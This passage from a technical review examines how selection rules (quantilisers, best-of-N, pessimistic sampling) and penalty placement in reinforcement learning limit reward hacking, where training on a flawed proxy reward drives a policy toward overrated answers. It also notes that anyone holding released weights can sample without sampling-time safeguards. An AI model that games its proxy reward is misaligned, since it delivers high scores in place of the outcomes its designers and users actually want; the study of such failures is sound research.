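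Carey tested the idea on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Reinforcement learners trained on a flawed proxy exploited it in all three. The hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned, so it leaned and fell over. Quantilisers did better than these learners on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The experiment is only indirect evidence about sampling, because Carey trained networks to imitate the best demonstrations instead of filtering the output of a finished policy.

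MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the factor 1/q compounds with each decision. Applying q = 0.1 separately to three decisions in a row may make some sequence of actions a thousand times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. With a language model, selecting among whole answers is therefore safer than selecting among tokens.

### Too many samples

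An online discussion, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes best-of-N as simpler than a quantiliser and almost as good. Like a quantiliser, best-of-N limits how much more likely an answer can become, in this case to at most N times its probability under the reference policy.

In the example, best-of-N returns A only if all N draws are A, which has probability 0.6^N. It returns C if even one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. The average true reward is therefore

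0.1 + 0.6 · 0.99^N − 0.2 · 0.6^N

| N | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

Up to N = 6, extra samples mostly replace A with the better answer B. After that, hardly any A remains, and C gradually displaces B. From N = 24 onwards, selection does worse than a single draw, although the proxy reward keeps rising.

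At its best, the rule achieves 0.656, well above the best KL penalty's 0.593, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. If the proxy gave C a score of 5.0 instead of 1.0, best-of-N would behave the same, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty would move much further towards C.

The best N depends on how common the overrated answer is, which the designer does not know. If C made up 10 per cent of the reference policy's answers, with the increase taken from B's share, the best N would be 1, which means no selection. If C made up 0.1 per cent, the best N would be 10.

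### What any selection rule can achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any rule could do if it can only sample from a reference policy, see how probable each answer was and score it with an imperfect reward model. Their bound depends on two quantities. One is ε, the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, which is 0.09 in the example. The other is the coverage coefficient of the good policy π\* that the designer hopes to match:

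Cov = E_π\*[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)]

The coefficient is 1 if the reference policy is already the good policy, π\*. If π\* always gives one answer, the coefficient is one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving that answer. It is therefore 2.6 for B and would be 100 for an answer that appears once in a hundred draws from the reference policy.

For a coefficient of 16 or more, they prove that every rule has some task on which it falls short of π\* by at least

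¼ · √Cov · ε

The rule may draw any number of samples. Errors on rare answers hardly affect the average error, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 100 can have an error of 10ε without raising the root mean squared error above ε. Such an answer may score high because it is excellent or because the reward model is wrong, and more sampling can't show which. With ε = 0.09 and a coefficient of 100, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.225. Only a more accurate reward model or a better reference policy can reduce it.

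Best-of-N does not reach this limit in general. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, its shortfall is at most about

Cov · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

Drawing more samples makes them more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the term divided by N. But it also increases exposure to the reward model's errors, which grows the term with √N. Even at the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N avoids this on every task. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of a thousand, the limit for the best rule would fall by the same factor, but the limit for best-of-N would fall only by a factor of about a hundred.

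N controls both how widely the rule searches and how much it relies on the scores, so a designer can't widen the search without also relying more on the scores.

### Rejection sampling

InferenceTimePessimism, the rule that Huang and colleagues propose instead, has a separate setting β for trust. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these answers is 1. This expression is an answer's weight.
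3. Go through a set of draws one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
4. Return the first answer accepted.

With β = 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.483, given enough samples. The weights are 0.17 for A, 2.17 for B and 5.17 for C, the largest possible weight. The rule therefore accepts A 3 per cent of the time, B 42 per cent of the time and C always. C is still seldom chosen, because the search usually accepts a B before any C appears. The final output is A 10 per cent of the time, B 85 per cent and C 5 per cent, which gives a true reward of 0.65.

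Training with a chi-squared penalty and the same β targets exactly these probabilities. The rule needs about five draws on average, and the result stays at 0.65 whether the designer allows 100 draws or 10,000. Matching the target probabilities of a KL penalty in the same way could take far more draws, because that penalty lets the probability of rare answers rise much more.

Again leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

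√Cov · ε + β · Cov + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√Cov makes all three parts equal, and their total then matches the limit for any rule, up to a constant. The bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so it guarantees a floor on performance, though performance can still decline toward that floor as N grows.

The experiments covered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. The table shows how much each rule changed the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, relative to the model's accuracy without selection:

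| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution helped with the weakest reward model and did little harm with the strongest. The new rule's average over all three tasks was higher than best-of-N's in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β but fixed N at 8,192. They suspect that the tasks were too easy for best-of-N, because their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when an answer is simply right or wrong.

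Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N on other grounds. Block also worked on InferenceTimePessimism, but this later paper measures success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats one from the reference policy. The reward model's error is measured by how often the model ranks a pair of answers wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and chi-squared regularisation can be arbitrarily worse than a variant the paper proposes.

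Best-of-N still deteriorates when N is too large, but the variant prevents this. It penalises a policy only for the amount by which an answer's probability exceeds M times its reference probability. A quantiliser with q = 1/M would incur no penalty, so the new rule is similar to Taylor's. Which analysis matters more depends on which failures the designer most wants to avoid. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as one loss each, which seems reasonable for a writing assistant but not for medical advice.

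### Predicting the reward model's features

The rules so far take the scores as they are and limit how far selection can follow them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, correct the scores before selecting, with a new way of measuring doubt:

1. Sample answers to a set of prompts from the language model. They need no labels.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record its internal features, the activations at one of its layers.
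3. Train a small network to predict those features from the text.
4. When a user sends a prompt, draw N answers, subtract λ times the squared prediction error from each score, and return the answer with the highest result.

The small network learns to predict the features of typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the answer is atypical and that its score is less reliable. Online learning algorithms sometimes use the same kind of error as an exploration bonus.

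The penalty has the same form as the uncertainty penalties designers use during training. In the example, subtracting the uncertainty column before selection gives a true reward of 0.69 at N = 6 and 0.70 at N = 100. As before, this works only if the uncertainty measure detects C.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K alone. They then tested it there, on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The language model had 3 billion parameters, and OASST supplied the scores. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512:

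| Task | Selection by | Peak | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

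On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two tasks, selecting by the penalty alone, which means returning the most typical answer, did better than combining it with the reward model's score. This is good evidence for the penalty, but it also suggests that the reward model was unfit for these tasks.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one case that Yu and colleagues examined, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

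The method was not very sensitive to the weight on the penalty. At N = 512, accuracy on GSM8K was about 80 or 81 per cent for any weight in the upper part of the range, compared with 71 per cent without the penalty. The choice of prediction target mattered more. When the network had to predict the features of a randomly initialised network, accuracy never exceeded 75 per cent. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a predictor can become good enough to predict the features of unusual answers too, so its error no longer identifies them.

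They argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. It can therefore reject an answer that is better than the usual ones and only slightly different. They also point out that Huang and colleagues struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N, whereas their own method beat best-of-N's peak on GSM8K by 3.3 points.

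The criticism is plausible, but the main results compare the new method only with ordinary best-of-N, so the evidence against InferenceTimePessimism is indirect. The feature predictor may be more selective, but it will also hold back some excellent answers.

### Choosing how far to go

A designer who keeps best-of-N can instead try to find the best N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point where true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. Its procedure for finding that point, HedgeTune, requires a one-time sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every prompt.

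HedgeTune first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Under best-of-N, the selected answer's percentile has density N · u^(N−1), so the expected true reward is

∫ t(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

where t(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

∫ t(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

A computer can solve this from the sample without running best-of-N at every setting. In the example, the solution is 5.65, which rounds to 6.

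The procedure relies on a theorem that average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.01 per cent, and 0 for all others. The average then rises to 0.60 at N = 3, falls below 0.01 by N = 60 and eventually climbs towards 1. The theorem does hold if true reward rises and then falls with the percentile, as is usually assumed in reward hacking, but a careful designer would still plot average true reward over the whole range of N.

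The same work introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one and returns the best of that many answers. If the proxy scores are percentiles, the resulting policy is almost the same as the ideal policy under a KL penalty. For the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal policy's. A designer can thus try penalties of different strengths by changing μ, without training a model for each one, but this does not make the proxy safer. In the example, the best true reward under Best-of-Poisson is 0.649, slightly less than with best-of-6.

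In one experiment, the team made the proxy misleading on the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They used HedgeTune to adjust a softer version of best-of-N, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. From about 50 samples onwards, this gave roughly 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. With trained reward models, tested on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, they also found that true reward peaked and then declined, and that they could avoid the decline by choosing the setting well. When a reward model conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

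HedgeTune chooses one setting for all prompts, although the right N can differ from prompt to prompt. Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, which adjusts to each prompt based on how the proxy scores are spread near the top. If few answers score close to the maximum, it selects almost as aggressively as best-of-N. If many do, it moves towards the chi-squared rule. Best-of-Tails did better than fixed rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with several combinations of language model and reward model. But, as with reward ensembles, the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the high ones are accurate.

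### The costs of leaving the model unchanged

One objection to selection is that the designer pays for it on every prompt, whereas training is mostly a one-time expense. A service that uses best-of-6 for a million prompts a day must generate and score six million answers. The draws can run in parallel, so users need not wait six times as long, but the computing bill is about six times as high. The extra expense is easier to justify for a difficult proof than for a casual question, and a designer can set N accordingly.

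A designer can avoid drawing N answers for every prompt by training the model to imitate the selection rule. *BOND* (2024) does this for best-of-N. It ranks an answer by drawing more answers from the reference policy and counting how many score no higher. It then trains the policy towards the answers that best-of-N would return, so that one draw can replace N. The policy reproduces the rule's mistakes too. In the example, a policy that imitated best-of-100 exactly would give C 63 per cent of the time. The designer also loses the main advantages of imposing caution at sampling, because they can no longer adjust N for each prompt or switch the selection off.

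Selection also leaves the model unchanged. If the reference policy gives a good answer once in a million draws, a designer needs about three million draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Training can gradually raise the probability of such answers by reinforcing partial successes. If the reference policy is already good, selection may lose little compared with training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) selects among N answers using predicted preferences between pairs, and it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model at summarising Reddit posts.

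Careful selection does not repair a bad reward either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about limits on optimisation in general and recommends combining them with improvements to the reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, selection worked best when it ignored the reward model's scores.

The most serious objection is that selection works only if whoever runs the model applies it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can apply the selection rule to every answer. If it publishes the weights, or if someone steals them, anyone who runs the model can sample from the reference policy without the rule and get any harmful answers it would have rejected. Caution that training has built into the weights is harder to remove, although further training can often undo it. Selection is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a provider's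 own reward errors, but not against deliberate misuse by someone who has the weights.

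## Whether the place makes a difference

Some of the formulas for imposing caution in different places are mathematically equivalent, but only under conditions that practical training often breaks. When those conditions hold, adding a KL penalty to the policy also makes the reward pessimistic, so designers can choose between the two for convenience. When they don't, the choice may affect the result.

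### A penalty as an imagined adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximising a reward minus a penalty on the policy is the same as maximising the worst reward that an imagined adversary could choose. For a single prompt and a KL penalty of weight β, the adversary may subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each answer. Negative amounts, which raise the reward, are also allowed. The adversary's budget is

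E_ref[exp(Δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1

where the average is over answers from the reference policy. Large reductions use up the budget quickly, and the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another.

To find the worst it can do to a policy π, define q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β). The budget then requires q to sum to at most 1. Solving for Δ and averaging over answers from π gives

E_π[Δ] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · E_π[log(π/q)]

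The last average cannot be negative, and it is zero when q = π. So the adversary's best choice is Δ = β log(π/π_ref), which costs the policy exactly the KL penalty:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over allowed Δ of E_π[r − Δ]

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. If the reference policy picks each action half the time and β is 0.1, the best penalised policy picks the first 95 per cent of the time. The adversary then lowers the first reward by 0.064 and raises the second by 0.236. Both rewards are now 1.036, so the policy cannot gain by changing how often it picks each one.

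The same calculation for the example with three answers, with β = 0.2, shows what kind of pessimism this is:

| Answer | Proxy reward | Reward after the adversary's change | Proxy minus uncertainty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The adversary lowers the reward for B, which the proxy scores correctly, and raises the reward for A. Its changes depend only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and for the best policy, each change equals the answer's advantage. A KL penalty is therefore a form of reward pessimism, but it does not replace an uncertainty estimate.

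Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps, provided that the learner counts the penalty at every step and includes future penalties in its values.

### A supervised loss as a pessimistic reward

Developers often add an ordinary supervised loss to preference training, so that the model also learns to imitate a set of good answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) connects this habit to pessimism. Its starting point is a policy trained against an adversarial reward model:

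max over π, min over r of { η · E[r(y) − r(y₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a baseline policy. L(r) is the reward model's error on the preference data, and η sets the strength of the pessimism. The inner step searches for a reward that scores the policy low relative to the baseline but still fits the data, much as PET does.

Suppose that swapping the order of the two steps does not change the result. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π_r is then the tilted reference policy from the KL solution, and the most it can achieve is β log Z. The same solution gives the baseline's average reward as

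β · E_base[log(π_r(y₀)/π_ref(y₀))] + β log Z

Subtracting this from β log Z cancels the awkward term. Apart from a constant, what remains to minimise is

ηβ · E_base[−log π_r(y₀)] + L(r)

The first term is the usual supervised loss on the baseline's answers. The second, with r written in terms of π_r, is the DPO loss. So a developer who minimises the sum of the two losses doesn't need to train a reward model, and in the ideal case gets the same policy as they would by training against a pessimistic reward.

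If the preference data contain no comparisons with answer C, the DPO loss does little to stop C from becoming more likely. The supervised loss works by raising the probability of the baseline's answers, which leaves less for C because probabilities must sum to 1. With β = 0.1, cutting C's probability tenfold relative to B's lowers C's implied reward by 0.23 relative to B's.

### Equal on paper, different in training

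Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence is exact for KL and entropy penalties. (An entropy penalty is essentially a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.) For other convex penalties, the penalised objective is in general only a lower bound on the worst case, so maximising it may be more cautious than necessary.

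They also allow the adversary a larger budget, which lowers the guarantee by a fixed allowance. The example with three answers needs this allowance. At β = 0.2, the original guarantee would be a reward of at least 0.62, but the true reward is 0.59. The guarantee doesn't cover the true rewards because they are outside the adversary's budget, as they always are when a proxy overrates some answers and underrates none. Including them requires an allowance of 0.13, which lowers the guarantee to 0.49.

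The main contribution of Liu and colleagues concerns rewards that look different but rank all policies the same way. Let Φ be any function of the state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. The additions cancel along the way, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant. An adversary's budget can contain many such rewards, and searching among them is wasted effort. Liu and colleagues keep one representative of each family and prove that every policy's worst-case return stays the same. In practice, they train a network to find Φ, subtract its contribution from the reward and then run PPO as usual.

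In theory, this does not change which policy is best. But across eight simulated robot tasks and video games, it raised the average score by 39 per cent with a KL penalty and by 18 per cent with an entropy penalty. On the HalfCheetah robot with a KL penalty, the score rose from 1,583 to 3,288. In a separate test on Walker2d with disturbed rewards, the removed part was put back a quarter at a time, and each addition lowered the return.

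The modest baseline scores left plenty of room for improvement, and each result comes from only five random seeds. Even so, the results give good reason to doubt that formally equivalent objectives are interchangeable in practice. The proofs compare ideal end points, while real training uses noisy gradients and stops early.

The placements are therefore equivalent when training finds the exact optimum, the penalty matches the adversary's budget, and either the task has only one decision or the learner carries later penalties back to earlier decisions. Actor-critic methods often don't carry these penalties back, by design.

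### The same penalty in the actor and the critic

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the choice in a framework called BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic). Let D(s) be the divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy in state s, and α its weight. They compare two versions:

| Version | Critic's target | Actor maximises |
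|---|---|---|
| Value penalty | r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − α · D(s′)) | E[Q(s, a)] − α · D(s) |
| Policy regularisation | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | E[Q(s, a)] − α · D(s) |

The names are a little misleading, because the value penalty version also penalises the actor. The comparison is between penalising both parts and penalising the actor alone.

The extended example, in which the learner first chooses between a safe outcome worth 0.65 and the state with three answers, shows what the extra term does. Suppose a KL penalty with a weight of 0.15 applies in the second state only, and the learner makes whichever first choice has the higher value:

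| Penalty in | Estimated value of entering | First choice | Probability of C after entering | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | Enter | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Critic only | 0.31 | Safe outcome | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Actor only | 0.68 | Enter | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.63 | Safe outcome | 0.12 | 0.65 |

When only the actor has the penalty, the policy is cautious once it reaches the second state, but the estimated value of entering that state doesn't include the penalty applied there. Adding the penalty to the critic lowers that estimate by 0.06, which is enough to change the first choice. This is an improvement only because the proxy overrates C. If C's true value were 1.0, as the proxy scores it, entering would yield 0.68, and the penalty in the critic would make the learner miss that return.

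The learner in the critic-only row earns 0.65 because a safe alternative happens to be available. If that alternative were worth 0.2 instead, the learner would enter, always pick C and earn 0.1. A penalty in the critic's target lowers the value of actions that lead to a doubtful decision, but it does not stop the actor from making that decision.

As with penalties on the states visited, the choice makes no difference to a chatbot's single reply. (Whether the KL term belongs in a language model's reward or directly in its loss is a separate question about gradients.)

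### Moving and removing the penalty

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated robots. For each robot they built five datasets of a million steps each, all collected by a partly trained policy with varying amounts of random noise. They searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths for each version and kept the setting that did best on average. The value penalty version did slightly better in most cases with all four measures of divergence they tried, but it was slightly more sensitive to the settings.

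That sensitivity matters because the search for good settings required running each policy on the simulated robot, which a designer with only a fixed dataset cannot do. Wu and colleagues tested whether the learned values could guide the choice of settings instead, and found that they poorly indicated real performance. They also found that reusing one version's best settings for another could reverse the result of a comparison. They suggest that good settings may matter more than any other difference between the methods.

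During evaluation, the agent drew ten actions from the learned policy at each step and took the one with the highest value by the critic's estimate. The critic therefore influenced behaviour directly as well as through the actor's training, and some of the value penalty's small advantage may have come from this selection.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a sharper test with a method called ReBRAC. It uses the squared distance from recorded actions as the penalty and gives the actor and critic separate weights:

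- the actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)²
- the critic's target is r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²)

Here a and â′ are the actions recorded in the dataset, and a′ is the policy's own next action. Tarasov and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Scores are averages over four random seeds, with 100 roughly equal to expert performance:

| Version | Simulated robots | Mazes | Robot hand | All tasks |
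|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Same weight for both | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |

Without the actor penalty, the method failed on most tasks, while removing the critic penalty lowered scores by less than a point. The critic penalty should help most in the mazes, where values must propagate back over many steps. Removing it there lowered scores by about three points, but scores on the largest mazes varied by around 25 points between seeds in the main experiments, so this difference could easily be chance.

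A third comparison comes from meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In *FOCAL*, Li, Yang and Luo (2020) applied the BRAC penalties to meta-learning from fixed datasets. They found that on complex tasks the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight before training converged. The weight was a million, for example, on a task in which a four-legged robot must run forwards or backwards.

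Such a weight makes the penalty far larger than the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a divergence of only 0.01 at each later step lowers the value by about 990,000 over a long task. Li and colleagues report huge negative values and exploding gradients in the critic. These gradients also harmed the network that identifies the task, so they trained that network separately. When they penalised only the actor on a walking robot, the values settled near the true return of about 200.

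The two results come from different robots, so they are more a reason to be careful about scale than evidence about placement. The values on the four-legged robot did eventually converge, while those of an earlier method without the penalty grew past 10¹¹. Li and colleagues kept the value penalty in their final settings for two of the four tasks that needed any penalty.

### Why the results differ

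BRAC and ReBRAC agree more than their headline numbers suggest. In both, adding a critic penalty to a working actor penalty made little difference. The large effect in ReBRAC comes from removing the actor penalty, a case that BRAC's comparison did not include.

The collapse happens because ReBRAC's critic training corrects Q(s, a) only for recorded actions. If the policy's next action a′ is far from the recorded one, the critic's penalty lowers the value of the recorded action that came before it but leaves the estimate for a′ unchanged. Without an actor penalty, nothing prevents the actor from moving towards an overrated action in the current state, as in the critic-only row of the extended example.

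Other forms of caution in the critic do lower the estimated value of the overrated action itself. Conservative Q-learning is one example. It has no penalty on distance in the actor, and it scored 73.6 on the simulated robots and 50.6 on the mazes in published results that Tarasov and colleagues collected. So the score of 11.4 is evidence against relying on that particular critic penalty, not against caution in value estimates generally. The score may also understate what that penalty could achieve, since the other settings stayed fixed when the actor penalty was removed.

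The other rows also included some caution in the critic. ReBRAC builds on TD3, whose targets use the lower of two critics' estimates. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and, according to work that Tarasov and colleagues cite, helps to prevent wild value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Removing layer normalisation almost halved the average score. These safeguards left less for an explicit critic penalty to fix. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a single critic sometimes failed to learn a good policy, and they used the lower of two critics' estimates when they compared the penalties.

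Most importantly, both ReBRAC penalties measure distance from the recorded actions rather than uncertainty. FOCAL's divergence also measures this distance, though differently. These experiments therefore show where to put a penalty on distance, but not where to put one on uncertainty.

SAC-N, a method described by Tarasov and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence on doubt. It trains many critics and relies on their disagreement. It beat all earlier methods on the simulated robots, so caution in the critic can be enough without a penalty on distance from the data. But it needed 500 critics for the Hopper robot and could not solve the mazes.

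### Using the same doubt in two ways

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, keep the uncertainty estimate fixed and vary how the learner uses it. Their rule applies it when the policy changes. If Â is the estimated advantage of an action and σ its standard error, the new policy is

π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp( w · Â / β ), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the typical size of a true advantage. A precise estimate has a weight near 1 and moves the policy fully. A very uncertain one has a weight near 0, so the action keeps roughly its current share. The alternative is ordinary pessimism about the values.

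Suppose that in the example with three answers, the current policy is the reference policy, β is 0.1, τ is 0.2, and the uncertainty column gives the standard errors. An update that ignores uncertainty raises the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.30. A pessimistic update penalizes C by subtracting the uncertainty, which lowers the probability to 0.003. The new rule instead reduces the effect of C's score, so the probability rises only to 0.012.

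The controlled test used 20 small grid worlds. In each round of training, the researchers calculated the exact values, added random noise of known size and passed the result to each rule. After 40 rounds, the new rule did better than every alternative, and subtracting the uncertainty did not help. In a more realistic setting, they added their rule to ReBRAC, using the disagreement between its two critics as the measure of uncertainty. This improved the average score across four simulated robots.

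The result supports using doubt in the policy update, but the grid worlds favour the new rule. The noise was unbiased and fresh at every round, so a bad action that looked good in one round would probably look worse in the next. With a fixed dataset, the same overestimate can persist and mislead every update. The test also recalculated exact values each time, so the subtracted uncertainty never carried back to earlier decisions. The test is therefore weak evidence about the main advantage of caution in value estimates. The rules also use different formulas, one multiplying and the other subtracting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of place.

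### Whether values or policies are the weak point

If poor value estimates are what usually limits offline learning, a designer should put most effort into the critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, doubt this. They first trained a value function and froze it, then compared three ways of turning it into a policy:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.
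- DDPG+BC adjusts the policy to raise its estimated value, with a penalty for making recorded actions unlikely.
- SfBC imitates the data, samples several actions from the imitation and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

The last of these is best-of-N, so the study compares two ways of regularising a policy with caution at sampling, using the same values for each. The researchers varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately, and averaged over all the combinations and eight random seeds. Some of the scores were:

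| Task | Value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, varying goals | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large maze, varying goals | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Cheetah robot | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah robot | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Hopper robot | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |

SARSA estimates the value of the behaviour policy, and CRL does the same for tasks with varying goals. IQL estimates the value of the best actions in the data. On the Cheetah robot, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC added 53 points with the SARSA values, while switching from IQL to SARSA added at most 30. DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of the 16 settings.

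These gaps suggest that the formula alone doesn't determine the outcome. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, AWR would produce exactly the KL-regularised solution, with the behaviour policy as the reference. In practice, it can only imitate actions in the dataset. DDPG+BC can follow the value function to a slightly better action nearby, even if that action isn't in the dataset.

All three value methods in the study learn without estimating the values of actions outside the data, so the comparison already excludes the main source of runaway overestimates. It therefore doesn't show that caution in the critic is unnecessary. As with ReBRAC, the effect of the actor objective becomes clear once the critic's estimates are reasonably reliable. The sampling method did best on the fixed-goal maze, which suggests that no single way of using the values is best on every task.

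Park and colleagues found another limit that moving a penalty may not fix. Policies often did well in states like those in the data but failed in the new states they reached during use. Collecting more varied data helped, even when the recorded behaviour was worse, and so did using the value function to adjust the policy during use. But the value function wasn't trained on data from those new states either, so a designer who relies on it there must again decide how far to trust its estimates.

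## Whether training converges, and to what

Saying that a training run converged can mean that the updates settled, that they settled at the best policy for the stated objective, or that this policy also has a high true reward. Each of these can hold without the next. In the example with three answers, the objective with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 has exactly one best policy, and an ideal optimiser finds it and stays there. But that policy nearly always gives the overrated answer C, so its true reward is far below that of the reference policy from which training started. Stopping the run halfway could easily have given a higher true reward.

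### When Bellman updates settle

For value learning, settling is easy to prove as long as the penalty stays fixed. Write the update as

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − u(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where u is a fixed penalty, such as MOPO's estimate of its simulator's error. Take two learners whose estimates differ by at most D for any state and action, and apply the update to both. The reward and the penalty are the same for both learners, so they cancel when we subtract one result from the other. The two maxima differ by at most D, because moving every number in a list by at most D cannot move the largest by more than that. After the update, the learners therefore differ by at most γD.

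Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. With γ = 0.9, 22 updates shrink any difference between two sets of values to less than a tenth of its original size, so repeated updates lead to a single set of values. Those are the correct values for a task with reward r − u. They can differ from the values of the original task by up to the largest penalty divided by 1 − γ, which here is ten times the largest penalty. An update that takes the minimum of two critics is also a contraction, because the minimum never changes by more than the larger change in the two critics.

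A penalty on the policy is harder to analyse, because the policy changes whenever the values do. Suppose that the actor and the critic both apply a KL penalty of weight α, and that the actor always finds its exact optimum. The value of a state is then

α · log Σ π_ref(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Adding D to every Q-value adds D to this expression, and raising a Q-value never lowers the expression, so the update is still a contraction.

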